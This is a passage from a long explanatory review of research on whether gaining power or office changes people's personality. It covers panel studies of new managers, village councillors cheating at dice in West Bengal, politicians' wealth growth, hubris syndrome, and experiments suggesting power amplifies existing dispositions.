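The researchers estimated b at 0.08 in the United States and 0.07 in Australia. Over two intervals, these estimates give a d of 0.37 for the Americans and 0.12 for the Australians. The American effect is about three times as large, but it built up over twenty years instead of eight, so both groups of leaders gained between 0.015 and 0.02 standard deviations a year.

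Li and colleagues argue that a leader's job forces people to be organised and reliable, and that this behaviour gradually becomes a habit. If Ruth's callousness could become slightly more habitual each month at the hospital, so could her diligence. In the Australian data, new leaders reported a faster increase in job demands than the employees did (d = 0.27), and this increase statistically accounted for their gain in conscientiousness. The evidence for this link is thin, because the 95% interval for the indirect effect nearly included zero (0.006 to 0.192), and people who become more hard-working may take on more work and then report a more demanding job.

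Li and colleagues also expected leaders to become more emotionally stable, but found no clear effect in either country. When they instead measured leadership by the number of people each American supervised, both traits rose. This might mean that larger teams change people more, but it was a supplementary analysis, and only 90 Americans had become leaders.

### Openness in the same Australian survey

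Nieß and Zacher (2015), in *Openness to Experience as a Predictor and Outcome of Upward Job Changes*, used the same Australian survey but defined a rise differently, as moving into a managerial or professional occupation between 2005 and 2009 and staying in it. They found 247 people who had done so and 1,710 who had remained in lower-ranked occupations. Professionals don't necessarily have subordinates, so some of the 247 gained status and skilled work without gaining much power.

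Openness to experience, which includes curiosity and a liking for new ideas, was the only Big Five trait that clearly predicted who moved up. People were about 39% more likely to move up for each extra point on the seven-point scale. Openness was also the only trait on which people who had moved up clearly differed afterwards from a matched group who had not. In 2009, those who had moved up averaged 4.40 for openness, compared with 4.18 for the matched group (d = 0.21).

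Nieß and Zacher take this as evidence that the new jobs made people more open, but two weaknesses in the matching could produce much of the difference. One is that the matched groups may already have differed in openness at the start. Nieß and Zacher report that no starting difference exceeded 0.20 standard deviations. Openness in 2005 correlated .74 with openness in 2009, so a starting difference of 0.20 would by itself lead to a difference of about 0.15 four years later. The actual starting difference may have been much smaller.

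The other weakness affects any study that matches people on imperfect questionnaires. Imagine two employees who both score 5 for openness. One belongs to a group that averages 5.4, and the other to a group that averages 5.0. Because each score contains some error, the first employee is probably more open than the second, and she will tend to score higher when they answer again, even if neither has changed. Let r be the reliability of the questionnaire, meaning the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. Let μ_L and μ_E be the averages, before matching, of the people who later rise and of those who don't. Then the groups should differ at the next test by:

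$$(1-r)(\mu_L - \mu_E)$$

The correlation between openness and moving up implies that people who later moved up began about 0.42 standard deviations higher in openness than the others. Because the openness scale had a reliability of .74, measurement error would leave an expected difference of about 0.11 (0.26 × 0.42) after matching, which is half of the effect that Nieß and Zacher found. Matching on education as well should reduce this error somewhat, because education is related to openness. But the two weaknesses together could, at worst, account for the whole effect.

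Even if the increase in openness is real, it may have come before the move. The Australians answered personality questions only in 2005 and 2009, and the future leaders in Germany became more open as their promotion approached.

### Why do the studies disagree about conscientiousness?

The four sets of results look like this:

| Study | People who rose | What counted as a rise | Period | Conscientiousness | Agreeableness |
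|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, United States | 90 | Supervising anyone | About 20 years | Rose (d = 0.37) | No significant change |
| Li and colleagues, Australia | 431 | Supervising other employees | 8 years | Rose (d = 0.12) | No significant change |
| Nieß and Zacher, Australia | 247 | Entering a managerial or professional occupation | 4 years | No significant difference | No significant difference |
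| Asselmann and colleagues, Germany | 2,683 | Entering a leadership position | 5 years before and after | Fell after promotion | Not listed in the abstract |

The two Australian results come from the same survey, so national differences can't explain why one shows a change only in conscientiousness and the other only in openness. The teams defined a rise differently and studied different periods. They also measured conscientiousness differently, since Li and colleagues used only three adjectives from the survey's longer list (orderly, disorganised and efficient). When such choices determine which trait appears to change, the changes are probably small.

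Timing may explain part of the contrast with Germany. The American leaders' conscientiousness rose significantly only after the second survey, when they were already supervising people. A study that stopped five years after promotion could have missed that rise, while surveys ten years apart could miss a temporary fall. Nieß and Zacher suggest that such a fall might occur because people who have achieved their goal of promotion may feel less need to strive.

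New managers may also compare themselves with different people. An employee who was the best-organised person in her team may feel disorganised among other managers, and rate herself lower without having changed. This could partly explain the fall in conscientiousness and extraversion in the German data. It would also tend to reduce the rise that Li and colleagues found.

The German questionnaire is also short. *Resilient entrepreneurs?* describes fifteen questions on the Big Five, about three per trait, asked in 2005, 2009, 2013, 2017 and 2019. Someone who became a manager in 2011 would have answered two years before and two years after the promotion, while someone promoted in 2012 would have answered three years before and one year after. Researchers therefore have to combine answers from people promoted in different years to trace how personality changes from year to year. This works well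 with thousands of leaders, if those promoted in different years are alike.

Matching could also have exaggerated the gains in the United States and Australia. The reliability of the conscientiousness scale at the first survey was .56 in the United States and .73 in Australia. If future leaders started 0.3 standard deviations above other employees, a figure chosen only for illustration, the error described above would produce an apparent gain of 0.13 in the United States, about a third of the effect there, and 0.08 in Australia, two-thirds of the effect there. Li and colleagues also gave the questionnaires to 150 other people twice, a week apart, and found higher reliabilities of at least .81, which would reduce both errors to about 0.06. The German panel suggests that future leaders do start higher, but in Australia, Nieß and Zacher found no sign that conscientious people were more likely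 to move up.

Another problem is that Li and colleagues counted people as new leaders only if they were still supervising others at the third survey. If careless supervisors had lost their positions by then, those who remained would seem to have become more conscientious as a group. Similarly, the comparison group left out anyone who later became a leader. Li and colleagues partly checked whether this exclusion mattered. Among people who were still employees at the second survey, those whose conscientiousness had risen were no more likely than others to be leaders by the third.

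A small long-term gain in conscientiousness is therefore plausible but not well established. Even if it occurs, it would offer little reassurance about corruption, because an official who keeps careful records and meets deadlines can be just as careful when stealing.

### Do new managers become less kind?

Agreeableness is more relevant to corruption, because it is the broad trait most closely tied to the dark ones. Li and colleagues found that becoming a leader made no significant difference to it in either country. Their Australian participants rated how well the words "sympathetic", "kind", "cooperative" and "warm" described them, and their American participants rated "caring", "soft-hearted" and "sympathetic". If power makes people callous and they notice it, these ratings should change.

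The published results don't include the size of the change in agreeableness, but we can roughly estimate what the studies could have detected. In Li and colleagues' Australian sample, a change in conscientiousness of d = 0.12 was significant. If they measured agreeableness about as precisely, they would probably have detected a fall of 0.2. In Nieß and Zacher's smaller sample, a difference of about 0.16 would have been significant. A large average fall in self-rated agreeableness is therefore unlikely, at least in the first four to eight years. However, the two studies use data from the same survey, so many of the same people may be in both. The American sample is too small to add much.

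This agrees with Anderson and colleagues' retest of their former students, in which disagreeableness was still unrelated to power.

Short questionnaires can detect a fall in agreeableness when a role produces one. Nieß and Zacher describe a study by Jackson and colleagues in which people who had entered military service were less agreeable five years later than a comparison group. This isn't evidence about power, since most recruits take orders rather than give them. But it shows that a few years in a demanding institution can make people rate themselves as less agreeable, which makes the absence of such a change among new managers more informative.

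*Climbing the Career Ladder Does Not Make You Happy* examined well-being in the five years before and after people became leaders. Leaders were happier and more satisfied with their lives than non-leaders, even before their promotion. Their life satisfaction rose slightly over the whole period, and their happiness, sadness and anxiety didn't change, but they became angrier after starting the job. The approach-inhibition theory predicts that power makes people happier, but these results suggest that happier people are more likely to become leaders. The increase in anger is the one warning sign, because it could affect leaders' staff, especially if the theory is right that powerful people restrain themselves less. It might also be a normal response to missed deadlines and quarrelling subordinates.

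### Influence in fraternities and sororities

The national panels rely on self-reports, but a one-year study of four fraternities and three sororities at the University of Illinois also collected ratings from fellow members. Participants rated themselves on 59 adjectives, both in general and as members of their organisation, and about two fellow members, on average, also rated each participant. Members rated each other's influence in the organisation too, and the researchers averaged these ratings, usually more than 30 per person, to measure power. A year later, 181 of the 364 participants answered again.

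At any one time, the influential members tended to be outgoing, assertive and dominant. But communal traits, meaning traits that serve other people as well as oneself, better predicted who would gain influence over the year, with correlations of at least .19 in both self-ratings and peer ratings. Sympathetic members gained influence, while cold, moody or irritable ones lost it. Assertive, self-promoting members had no clear advantage once the researchers accounted for communal traits.

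Sympathetic people gained influence, but the influential people weren't noticeably more sympathetic. This is odd, because if warmth brings influence year after year, warm members should eventually hold most of it. Perhaps assertive people take the lead when a group first forms and warm people only gradually catch up. Or the corruption account may be right, and warm people lose their warmth after they gain influence.

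The researchers found no sign of that loss. Members who started the year with more influence didn't become less communal, by their own account or by others'. There was weak evidence that they came to see themselves as more assertive and self-directed within the organisation (a correlation of .17), but neither their general self-descriptions nor their peers' ratings showed the same change. Ratings on some single adjectives, such as "persuasive" and "dominant", did rise, but with 59 adjectives and three kinds of rating, chance alone would make about nine of the 177 possible results significant.

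Even a real increase in dominance would be only a small part of what the corruption account predicts. These students also had only mild power. An influential fraternity member can sway a vote or decide who feels welcome at a party, but he usually can't cut anyone's pay, and his friends can stop listening to him. Warmth probably matters more in such a group than in a company where managers choose other managers. A year may also be too short for small changes to add up.

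Half of the original participants are missing from the follow-up. Many had graduated, but members who described themselves as less communal within the organisation were slightly more likely to leave. Among those who stayed, the ones whom others saw as less communal were slightly less likely to answer again. If influence made a few people less communal and they then left the organisation or ignored the survey, the researchers would have missed the change most relevant to whether power corrupts.

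### What could the averages hide?

Li and colleagues' panels also lacked some data for 29 of the 90 new American leaders and 89 of the 431 new Australian leaders. The researchers used a statistical method that draws on all the answers people did give. It works if those answers predict the missing ones well, but not if people stopped answering because their personalities had changed.

Even with complete data, an average can barely move while a few people change a lot. If power lowered the agreeableness of one manager in twenty by a full standard deviation and did not affect the rest, the average would fall by only 0.05 standard deviations, which none of these studies could detect. Yet a company with 400 managers would have 20 who had become much harsher.

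Amplification could also leave the average unchanged, if kind people became kinder and callous people more callous. To detect this, researchers would have to check whether new leaders' scores had spread further apart than the comparison group's, or whether agreeableness had fallen further in people who began with low levels of it. Li and colleagues recommend studying how people differ in their response to promotion, but in their own study they report the general trend.

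Measures of broad traits can also miss changes in dark ones. Suppose ten years of power raise a manager's Machiavellianism by 0.3 standard deviations, and agreeableness falls only as much as its correlation of −.5 with Machiavellianism implies. Agreeableness would then fall by 0.15 standard deviations (0.3 × 0.5), about the smallest change the Australian studies could detect. Entitlement could be even harder to find. A manager can consider herself warm and sympathetic while believing she deserves the largest bonus and needn't follow the expenses policy, and none of the agreeableness questions would reveal that belief.

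Ruth may also be wrong about her own warmth. If her staff stop telling her when she has been unfair, she will keep describing herself as kind, however she behaves. Ratings from colleagues before and after her promotion would help, but the same people would have to judge her both times, and they might resent her new rank. Ratings from her family would avoid that problem but could miss behaviour limited to work. The general questions in the national surveys could miss it too, because a manager who is harsh at work and gentle at home may accurately describe herself as fairly kind.

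Finally, the people in these studies didn't have much power. A random sample of a country contains many supervisors and very few chief executives, and Li and colleagues count anyone who supervises even one trainee as a leader. Most of the new leaders presumably had bosses, and staff who could complain about them. The results are reasonably good evidence that ordinary promotions don't make most people think of themselves as less kind, but they can't show what happens to someone who commands thousands of people and answers to almost nobody.

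## Does winning and holding political office change politicians?

Holding office changes how politicians behave, but there is little evidence that it gives them darker personalities. In Zambia, holding office made politicians more inclined to return favours. In several Indian states, election winners grew richer faster than runners-up. In West Bengal, experienced village councillors seem to have cheated slightly more at dice than newly elected ones. The claim that high office makes leaders arrogant and reckless rests mainly on accounts of their lives.

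### Returning favours in Zambia

*Effect of holding office on the behavior of politicians* (Enemark, Gibson and colleagues, 2016) tested whether officials learn reciprocity, the tendency to repay what other people do for you, in office or whether politics recruits people who already have it. Zambian politicians who had narrowly won or lost an earlier election played games that measured reciprocity. Because luck largely decides close contests, the narrow winners and losers should have started out alike. The researchers found that holding office increased reciprocity.

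This is more direct evidence than a comparison of politicians with the public, but some of the difference between winners and losers could come from the effect of losing. A candidate who did many favours and still lost may decide that favours aren't worth doing. Winners will also look more reciprocal than they are if those who agree to take part are mostly the obliging ones.

The trust game is a common way to measure reciprocity. One player has 100 rupees and can send any part of it to a stranger. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the stranger decides how much to return. If the first player sends 50, the stranger receives 150. A selfish stranger keeps it all. If the stranger returns 75, the first player ends up with 125.

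Some people would return money simply because they are generous. To isolate reciprocity, researchers need to know how much the same person would give away if the money had just been a windfall:

$$\text{reciprocity} = R(3x) - G(3x)$$

A person's reciprocity is the amount they return out of the tripled sum minus the amount they would give out of an equal sum that nobody had entrusted to them. Someone who returns 75 out of 150 but would have given away 40 in the second case has a reciprocity of 35.

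Reciprocity isn't a dark trait. In a game that ends after one round, returning the money costs the player something and brings nothing back, so a purely calculating person would keep it. But bribery depends on reciprocity too, because no court will enforce a bribe. Suppose a builder wants a contract that would bring him a profit of V, and an official asks for a bribe of B in advance. If q is the chance that the official keeps her side of the deal, the bribe is worth paying only when:

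$$qV > B$$

With a profit of 100,000 and a bribe of 30,000, the builder needs to believe that the official will keep her word at least 30% of the time. An official known for returning favours is therefore easier to bribe, but she is also easier to work with honestly. A legislator can vote for her road this month and count on her to vote for his school the next. Enemark and colleagues list corruption, vote trading, bargaining between branches of government and help for constituents as exchanges that require reciprocity. Their result shows that office can change a politician's conduct, but not whether the public gains or loses.

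### Are experienced politicians less honest?

*Selecting the Best of Us?* (Chaudhuri, Iversen and colleagues, 2020) measured dishonesty more directly, among village councillors in the Indian state of West Bengal. The researchers tested 195 people who had just won a seat for the first time, 205 who had already served at least one five-year term, and 100 ordinary citizens from the same area. The new councillors had not yet started work, so the job could not have changed them.

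Everyone threw a die 30 times in private and earned 5 rupees for each six they reported. Honest people would average five sixes. Citizens reported an average of 10.2, new councillors 7.7 and experienced councillors 8.5. If q is the share of other throws that people falsely report as sixes, the expected total is:

$$\text{reported sixes} = 5 + 25q$$

That makes the cheating rate, q, about 21% for citizens, 11% for new councillors and 14% for experienced ones.

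If the new councillors are a fair picture of what the experienced ones were like before they took office, the gap between experienced councillors and citizens splits into an effect of office and an effect of selection:

$$8.5 - 10.2 = (8.5 - 7.7) + (7.7 - 10.2)$$

Holding office raised the number of sixes people reported by 0.8, while selection lowered it by 2.5. On these figures, power made people somewhat less honest, but those who had held it were still more honest than their neighbours. This is the opposite of what people usually suspect of politicians, and it contrasts with Hanna and Wang's finding that students in Bangalore who cheated were keener on government jobs. A council seat in West Bengal paid a stipend of 1,000 rupees a month, and many seats are reserved in rotation for women or disadvantaged castes, which often stops sitting councillors from running again. Chaudhuri and colleagues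 suggest that low pay and high turnover bring in a different kind of politician.

One weakness of the comparison with citizens is that the researchers typically met politicians in the council office and citizens at home or in their shops. People may cheat less in a public building, even when nobody is watching the die.

The effect of experience is also uncertain. New and experienced councillors' average scores did not differ significantly, but a rank-based test found a significant difference (p < .03). After adjusting for factors such as age, education and land, the researchers estimated that experienced councillors reported about one more six than new ones. They caution that they compared different people rather than following the same people over time.

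The two groups had entered politics in different circumstances. About 93% of the new councillors belonged to the state's ruling party, compared with about 71% of the experienced ones. Also, 161 of the 205 experienced councillors were leaving office because they had lost or not stood again. Someone who will never face the voters again has less reason to protect a reputation for honesty, and someone who has just lost may feel that the system owes him something. Leaving out the 44 experienced councillors who had won again gave similar results, but this only shows that the result holds for those who were leaving, and a councillor in the middle of a secure term might behave differently.

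### Did office change women more than men?

In a second paper on the same councillors, Chaudhuri, Iversen and colleagues (2021), in *Time in Office and the Changing Gender Gap in Dishonesty*, looked at women and men separately. The intervals below follow from the published standard errors:

| | New councillors' average | Experienced councillors' average | Difference after adjustment (95% interval) |
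|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 7.5 | 9.2 | 2.3 (0.7 to 4.0) |
| Men | 7.9 | 7.9 | 1.0 (−0.8 to 2.8) |

The researchers conclude that time in office makes women, but not men, more dishonest. The evidence for women is reasonable, though the same caution about comparing different people applies. The evidence doesn't show that men are unaffected, because the interval for men includes an increase as large as the women's. The two effects differ by 1.3 sixes, with an interval from about −0.7 to 3.3. The researchers call this difference statistically significant, but the figures in the paper's table don't support that.

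Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest that women might cheat more after a term in office because they enter office more cautious than men and then lose some of that caution. The researchers asked everyone how much of 100 rupees they would put into a gamble with an even chance of tripling the stake or losing it. New women councillors staked about 9 rupees less than new men. Experienced women staked about 8 rupees more than new women, though that difference could be due to chance.

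If this is right, the women's willingness to take risks changed, but not necessarily their morals. A new councillor might want the extra money just as much but fear being found out. However, nobody could catch a cheat in this game, so that fear should have affected only people who doubted that their throws were private.

There was no clear sign that experienced councillors were less generous. When dividing 100 rupees between themselves and a stranger, experienced and new councillors of the same sex gave almost the same amount, and the figures make a fall of more than about 8 rupees unlikely. In the trust game, experienced men returned a slightly larger share than new men (by about 4 percentage points) and women barely differed, but neither difference was clearly distinguishable from zero. The Zambian increase in reciprocity may not occur everywhere, although the Indian estimates are too imprecise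 to rule out a similar increase. The 2021 paper cites the Zambian result as a sign that experience makes corruption more likely, but it could equally mean that experienced politicians keep more of their honest promises.

The councillors' stated attitudes didn't match their behaviour. For example, the researchers asked whether it was acceptable for a politician to request a small gift from a schoolteacher in exchange for approving a welfare card without the right documents. In the 2021 analysis, experienced men were 9 to 17 percentage points more likely than new men to say such acts were unacceptable, and experienced women also tended to disapprove more than new women. The 2020 paper had found no systematic difference between experienced and new councillors in the same survey, so the result seems to depend on which other factors researchers adjust for. Neither analysis suggests that experienced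 politicians came to see corruption as acceptable, though they may have learned what a respectable councillor is supposed to say.

The two papers also differ on whether the survey came before or after the games. The order matters because answering seven questions about corruption might affect how honestly someone reports a die roll.

Experience in office can also improve results. Chaudhuri and colleagues cite a study by Afridi, Iversen and Sharan, which found more administrative lapses and more losses from public programmes in Indian villages with a woman as council head, but only during her first year. New leaders may lose money because they don't yet know how to stop others from taking it. If leaders become both more dishonest and more competent in office, the two changes could partly cancel out in public records.

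### How fast do winners get richer?

Candidates for higher office in India have to disclose their assets, and Fisman, Schulz and Vig used these disclosures to compare election winners with runners-up. According to a summary by Chaudhuri and colleagues, the study covered states chosen for their high levels of corruption, including Bihar and Uttar Pradesh. Winners' assets grew significantly faster per year than those of runners-up. Fisman, Schulz and Vig considered this consistent with politicians using office for private gain and having more opportunity to do so as they rise.

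A small difference in annual wealth growth can add up to a lot of money. Suppose a winner and a runner-up each start with 10 million rupees. If the winner's wealth grows by 12% a year and the runner-up's by 8%, they will have about 17.6 million and 14.7 million after five years, a gap of 2.9 million. The winner may have lawfully saved 1.5 million of that by putting aside an extra 300,000 a year from official pay. The other 1.4 million might have come from bribes, land bought on inside information, or luck.

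Disclosures also miss some of the people and money that matter most. Candidates declare their assets when they run, so researchers can calculate growth only for people who ran at least twice. This excludes a politician who made a fortune in one term and retired, as well as a runner-up who left politics for business. Politicians can also leave bribes off the disclosure form. If winners hide more than runners-up do, the published gap understates the winners' gains.

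Even a reliable figure for bribes wouldn't show whether office changes a politician's character. A man who takes his first bribe a month after winning may have been willing to take one for years without anyone offering. A close-election comparison can show only that he wouldn't have had the money if he had lost. Chaudhuri and colleagues add that the study can't show whether dishonest people are more likely to win, because it has no comparison group of ordinary citizens.

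Members of the same institution may respond differently to the chance to get rich. Baskaran and colleagues, cited in the 2021 paper on West Bengal, found that the assets of women in Indian state assemblies grew 10 percentage points a year more slowly than men's. Women may be more honest, or they may be offered fewer bribes because they are less well connected.

Berg (2020), in *On the Returns to Holding Political Office*, found that winning local office in Sweden had no effect on income in either the short or the long run. She used data on everyone who ran for office there between 1991 and 2006, and compared people who just won a local seat with people from the same party who just missed one. Members of the national parliament do gain, but Berg (2020), in *Politicians’ Payments in a Proportional Party System*, attributes this mostly to their relatively high pay while in office. The two papers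 show that holding power doesn't automatically make people rich, and they fit the idea that the opportunities a job offers matter at least as much as the person who holds it. They can't prove that Swedish politicians are honest, because income records wouldn't show bribes.

Holding office can also benefit a politician's family. *Do Politicians' Relatives get Better Jobs?* used close elections to study people who shared a family name with a local official. Having a presumed relative in office raised their chance of a managerial job by 0.48 percentage points. The paper describes this as an increase of more than 19%, which implies a rise from about 2.5% to 3%. The officials may have arranged these jobs, but employers could also have hired the relatives without being asked, in the hope of a favour. These results are therefore even weaker evidence about an official's character than growth in the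 official's own wealth is.

### Hubris syndrome

In 2009 David Owen, a former British foreign secretary who trained as a doctor, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed that political office can give leaders something like a personality disorder, which they named "hubris syndrome". According to *The Hungarian hubris syndrome*, they described it as a disorder that political leaders acquire because of their success, and based the idea on politicians' behaviour and medical histories. Some of their fourteen diagnostic criteria concern a leader's way of speaking and choice of words.

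Selten (2023) argues in *Consider the hubris syndrome for inclusion in our classification systems* that psychiatrists should recognise hubris syndrome. He describes it as exaggerated pride, contempt for others and a weaker grip on reality, which emerge or increase markedly after someone gains great power or achieves overwhelming success. He wants to classify it as a personality change without a physical cause in the brain. He argues that it differs from personality disorders, which usually begin in late adolescence or early adulthood, because it may start after a person has held substantial power for a long time.

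But the age at which the behaviour appears can't show whether office changed a politician's personality. A man might feel contempt for most people from the age of twenty but hide it as a junior member of parliament, because he needs his colleagues' support. After two landslide victories he no longer needs it, and he starts to humiliate ministers in meetings. To an observer, he would seem to have acquired a disorder at fifty-five. The amplification account predicts this behaviour without any change in his personality.

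*Child, family, and narcissistic political leadership* compares Hitler, Putin and Trump and looks for the origins of their narcissism in their upbringing. But it also claims that power awakens narcissism. It notes that hubris and narcissism overlap and can occur together, and that researchers haven't established how they are related. If narcissism contributes to hubris, as the paper suggests, then some of the hubris that seems to come from holding office has origins long before a politician's first election.

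Overskeid (2016), in *Power and Autistic Traits*, asks whether powerful people had their traits before they gained power. He argues that some traits common among autistic people, such as aloofness and intense interest in a few subjects, help people gain and keep power. These are not dark traits, since someone can find small talk difficult without being callous. One of his examples is Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister from 1957 to 1963. Biographers describe Macmillan as lecturing his colleagues and being unable to listen, which could easily be mistaken for arrogance brought on by office. But they also describe him as a shy child who was lonely at home and unpopular at school.

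Overskeid's case has the same weakness as a diagnosis of hubris syndrome. He selected quotations from biographies of people who reached top office, so his evidence leaves out the many lonely children who never did. Much of his account of how powerful people behave also relies on power-priming experiments, and several of their best-known results have failed to replicate.

### How easily could a biographer find the syndrome?

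Biographers know how a leader's career ended, and that can colour their judgement. They may call a prime minister who ignored his generals arrogant if the war went badly, but resolute if it went well. A psychiatrist who diagnoses him from books relies on these judgements, and can't interview or test him.

With a long list of criteria, some leaders will also meet several by chance. Suppose a diagnosis required any three of fourteen signs, and a determined reader could find each sign in 10% of leaders, whether or not power had changed them. If the signs were independent, the share of unchanged leaders who qualified would be:

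$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{14}{k}(0.1)^k(0.9)^{14-k} \approx 16\%$$

If the reader could find each sign in 20% of leaders, the share would rise to about 55%. Real signs tend to occur together, which changes these numbers. The only way to learn the true rate is to apply the same criteria to a comparison group, such as long-serving ministers who never led a government, or leaders of the opposition. The judges should not know who had held the top job, though that is hard to arrange with famous people.

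Heads of government are also few, and they differ from other people in more than power. Someone who takes office at 58 and leaves at 68 has spent ten years often sleeping badly and making decisions under constant pressure. Exhaustion, some illnesses and some medicines can make people impatient and careless. A doctor could mistake early dementia for recklessness, particularly if the leader's staff conceal other symptoms. Ministers of the same age in demanding posts would be a better comparison than the leader's younger self.

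Owen and Davidson claim that the syndrome usually fades after a leader loses power, but this may not distinguish it from a lifelong disorder, because most explanations predict some fading. A prime minister who was always contemptuous would do less visible harm after leaving office, when she no longer had ministers to humiliate or an army to command. Biographers also pay less attention to former leaders, so contempt for a neighbour or a secretary may go unrecorded. If the syndrome comes from a loss of honest feedback, she should recover once she has fewer flatterers. If lack of sleep contributes, having more time to sleep should also help.

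### Can a leader's speech show the change?

Recordings of speech avoid some of these problems. Politicians talk in public for decades, often starting long before they reach high office, and a researcher can count words without knowing how a career ended. *The Hungarian hubris syndrome* looks for hubris syndrome among Hungarian prime ministers, using features of speech that earlier work suggested could be markers of it. It analyses spontaneous speech, which is sensible because a speechwriter's words reveal little about the prime minister.

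A marker of hubris syndrome is useful only if researchers have checked it against leaders known to have the syndrome. But the known cases are leaders whom somebody diagnosed from their public behaviour, including how they talked. If the marker picks out the same leaders, it may only reflect the impression that led to the diagnosis.

A prime minister's speech would also change even if her personality did not. When she moves from opposition to government, she goes from asking questions and criticising to announcing and defending decisions, so she has more reason to say "I decided" and "I am certain". Interviewers ask her about different subjects, and in a crisis she may try to sound surer than she feels. To separate changes in personality from the effects of the job, researchers could compare her with other prime ministers at the same stage, or see whether her speech keeps changing between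 her third year and her eighth, when the job is much the same. Those later changes could still be due to age, so researchers would also need recordings of politicians who grew older without gaining power.

### A study that could detect a change in personality

None of the studies described here measured dark traits in the same politicians before and after an election. The Zambian and Indian studies used games, the studies of wealth used financial records, and the work on hubris syndrome relies on public behaviour. Disagreeable legislators seemed to do better in the Belgian study, but they took their personality test after the election.

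A good study would start by giving candidates questionnaires on narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, preferably before the campaign, since future managers in Germany began to change years before their promotion. It would add a game with real money, such as the die task, and ratings from people who know the candidates well, because ambitious people have reasons to flatter themselves. After the election, researchers would repeat all of this with narrow winners and narrow losers. If W and L are the average scores of winners and losers, before (1) and after (2), then:

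$$\text{effect of office} = (W_2 - W_1) - (L_2 - L_1)$$

If winning and losing candidates both started at an average of 2.50 on a five-point scale of dark traits, and four years later the winners averaged 2.62 and the losers 2.54, office would have raised the winners' scores by 0.08 points. The standard deviation was 0.70 among the German candidates in the survey by Maier and colleagues, so that increase would be an effect size (d) of about 0.11. If only the losers' scores had changed, that would suggest an effect of defeat.

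Researchers would need a lot of close contests. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d, the number of people required in each group is roughly:

$$n = \frac{15.7\,(1-r^2)}{d^2}$$

where r is the correlation between people's scores at the two tests. With r at .7, detecting a d of 0.2 takes about 200 winners and 200 losers. If only 60% of them answer the second time, the study has to begin with about 670 people. If one in ten of the 1,632 German candidates had been in a close contest, that survey would have included about 160 suitable people, so researchers would need to combine roughly four times as many elections as the six it covered. Detecting a d of 0.1 would take four times as many again. These are minimums, because a close-election comparison usually also has to adjust for how close each result was.

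The same data could test the other accounts. If office amplifies existing traits, the gap between winners who started with high scores and winners who started with low ones should widen. If the effect of office fades, the scores of politicians who lose their seats at the next election should move back towards those of candidates who never won.

A study like this would still include hardly any heads of government, and hubris syndrome is mostly a claim about them. To test that claim, researchers would have to assess ambitious politicians early in their careers, keep the results confidential, and wait twenty or thirty years for a few of them to lead a government.

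## Who changes with power, and under what conditions?

In several experiments, power made self-interested people more selfish, while considerate people stayed the same or became more generous. This supports the amplification account, but most of the experiments were small and many relied on power priming. A slight change in the situation may also cancel the effect. Having to answer to others and feeling responsible for them seem to help, though the evidence is mostly about how powerful people feel and talk, not what they do.

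### Keeping score and caring about morality

Psychologists call people exchange-oriented if they expect a favour of equal value in return for each one they do, and communal if they help according to need. Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh (2001), in *Relationship orientation as a moderator of the effects of social power*, predicted that power would make exchange-oriented people think of their own interests and communal people think of their responsibilities. They brought power to mind with words in one study and with cues in the surroundings in two others.

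According to Nautilus' *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self* (2017), people primed with power left more of a set of tasks to their partner if they were exchange-oriented and took on more themselves if they were communal. Guinote, Weick and Cai (2012) report in *Does Power Magnify the Expression of Dispositions?* that power lowered communal people's prejudice scores and raised those of exchange-oriented people.

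DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*, found a similar split for moral identity, which is how central qualities such as fairness and honesty are to a person's sense of self. They surveyed 173 working adults and ran an experiment with 102 students (numbers from Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts*). Some students wrote about a time when they felt powerful, and others wrote about an ordinary day. They then shared a pool of 500 points with other people, and each could take up to ten. Taking more improved their own chance of winning a $100 lottery.

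In both the survey and the experiment, feeling powerful was associated with more selfish behaviour among people with a weak moral identity and less among people with a strong one. DeCelles and colleagues propose that this happens because power makes people with a strong moral identity more alert to the moral side of a decision and people with a weak one less alert.

All three studies by Chen and colleagues and the DeCelles experiment used priming, so the usual doubts about priming apply. The survey avoids those doubts but can't show that feeling powerful caused the behaviour. However, large replications that find no average effect of priming don't quite rule out this kind of result, because opposite effects on two kinds of people would cancel out. Researchers could check for this in existing data.

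### Evidence from leaders

In an experiment by Van Dijk and De Cremer, as Nautilus describes it, groups of four Dutch students shared a pool of 400 tokens. Each student could take some, and the researchers doubled what was left and divided it equally. Taking a token therefore gained the taker half a token and reduced the other three students' combined share by 1.5 tokens. Rather than reminding students of power, the researchers told some that they were their group's leader. Competitive and individualistic students took more as leaders than as followers, and said they felt entitled to more. Cooperative students didn't take more as leaders. But being called the leader isn't the same as controlling anyone's pay, so this may be an effect of status.

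Wisse and Sleebos found that, among 225 managers, subordinates rated the more Machiavellian ones as more abusive, and the link was stronger when the manager's position seemed more powerful. We would expect this pattern if power amplifies existing traits, but also if bullying made a Machiavellian manager's position feel more powerful.

In the best experiment with real money, however, Bendahan and colleagues gave leaders more control over their followers' payments, and honest leaders' selfish choices increased about as much as everyone else's. Perhaps a title alone affects only people who already feel entitled, but nearly everybody becomes more selfish when the temptation is large enough.

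### Character or circumstances?

Guinote has argued that power makes people focus on their current goal, whatever it is. She, Weick and Cai tested whether power amplifies character or makes people respond more strongly to their circumstances.

In the most relevant of their three experiments, 86 students answered questions that classed them as selfish or cooperative. A week later, the researchers told some of them that their opinion would count for 60% of a decision about a new university-wide scheme, and told the others that theirs would count for nothing. Everyone then unscrambled some sentences and played a game with a partner. Each player had five tokens, worth 10 points if kept and 20 to the partner if given away. When the sentences were neutral, the students gave away this many tokens on average:

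| | Without power | With power | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish students | 2.62 | 1.36 | −1.26 |
| Cooperative students | 2.42 | 3.67 | +1.25 |

Averaged over the two groups, power made almost no difference. Anyone who hadn't measured the students' dispositions would have concluded that it did nothing.

Other students unscrambled sentences that went against their disposition, with words about cooperation for selfish students and words about competition for cooperative ones. Among these students, those with power behaved no differently from those without it.

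The other two experiments had similar results. In one, 64 students imagined being a managing director or an employee and then judged someone who had told a friend that he smelled, or someone who accepted party invitations from people he disliked. "Directors" relied more than "employees" on the traits they habitually notice in people, such as rudeness, but not if a word puzzle had just brought a different trait to mind. In the other, 30 people who were waiting to act as managers or subordinates chose charities to receive some leftover research money. Managers favoured the charities that had come to mind first two weeks earlier when they saw a blank screen, but not when they saw a list of well-known charities.

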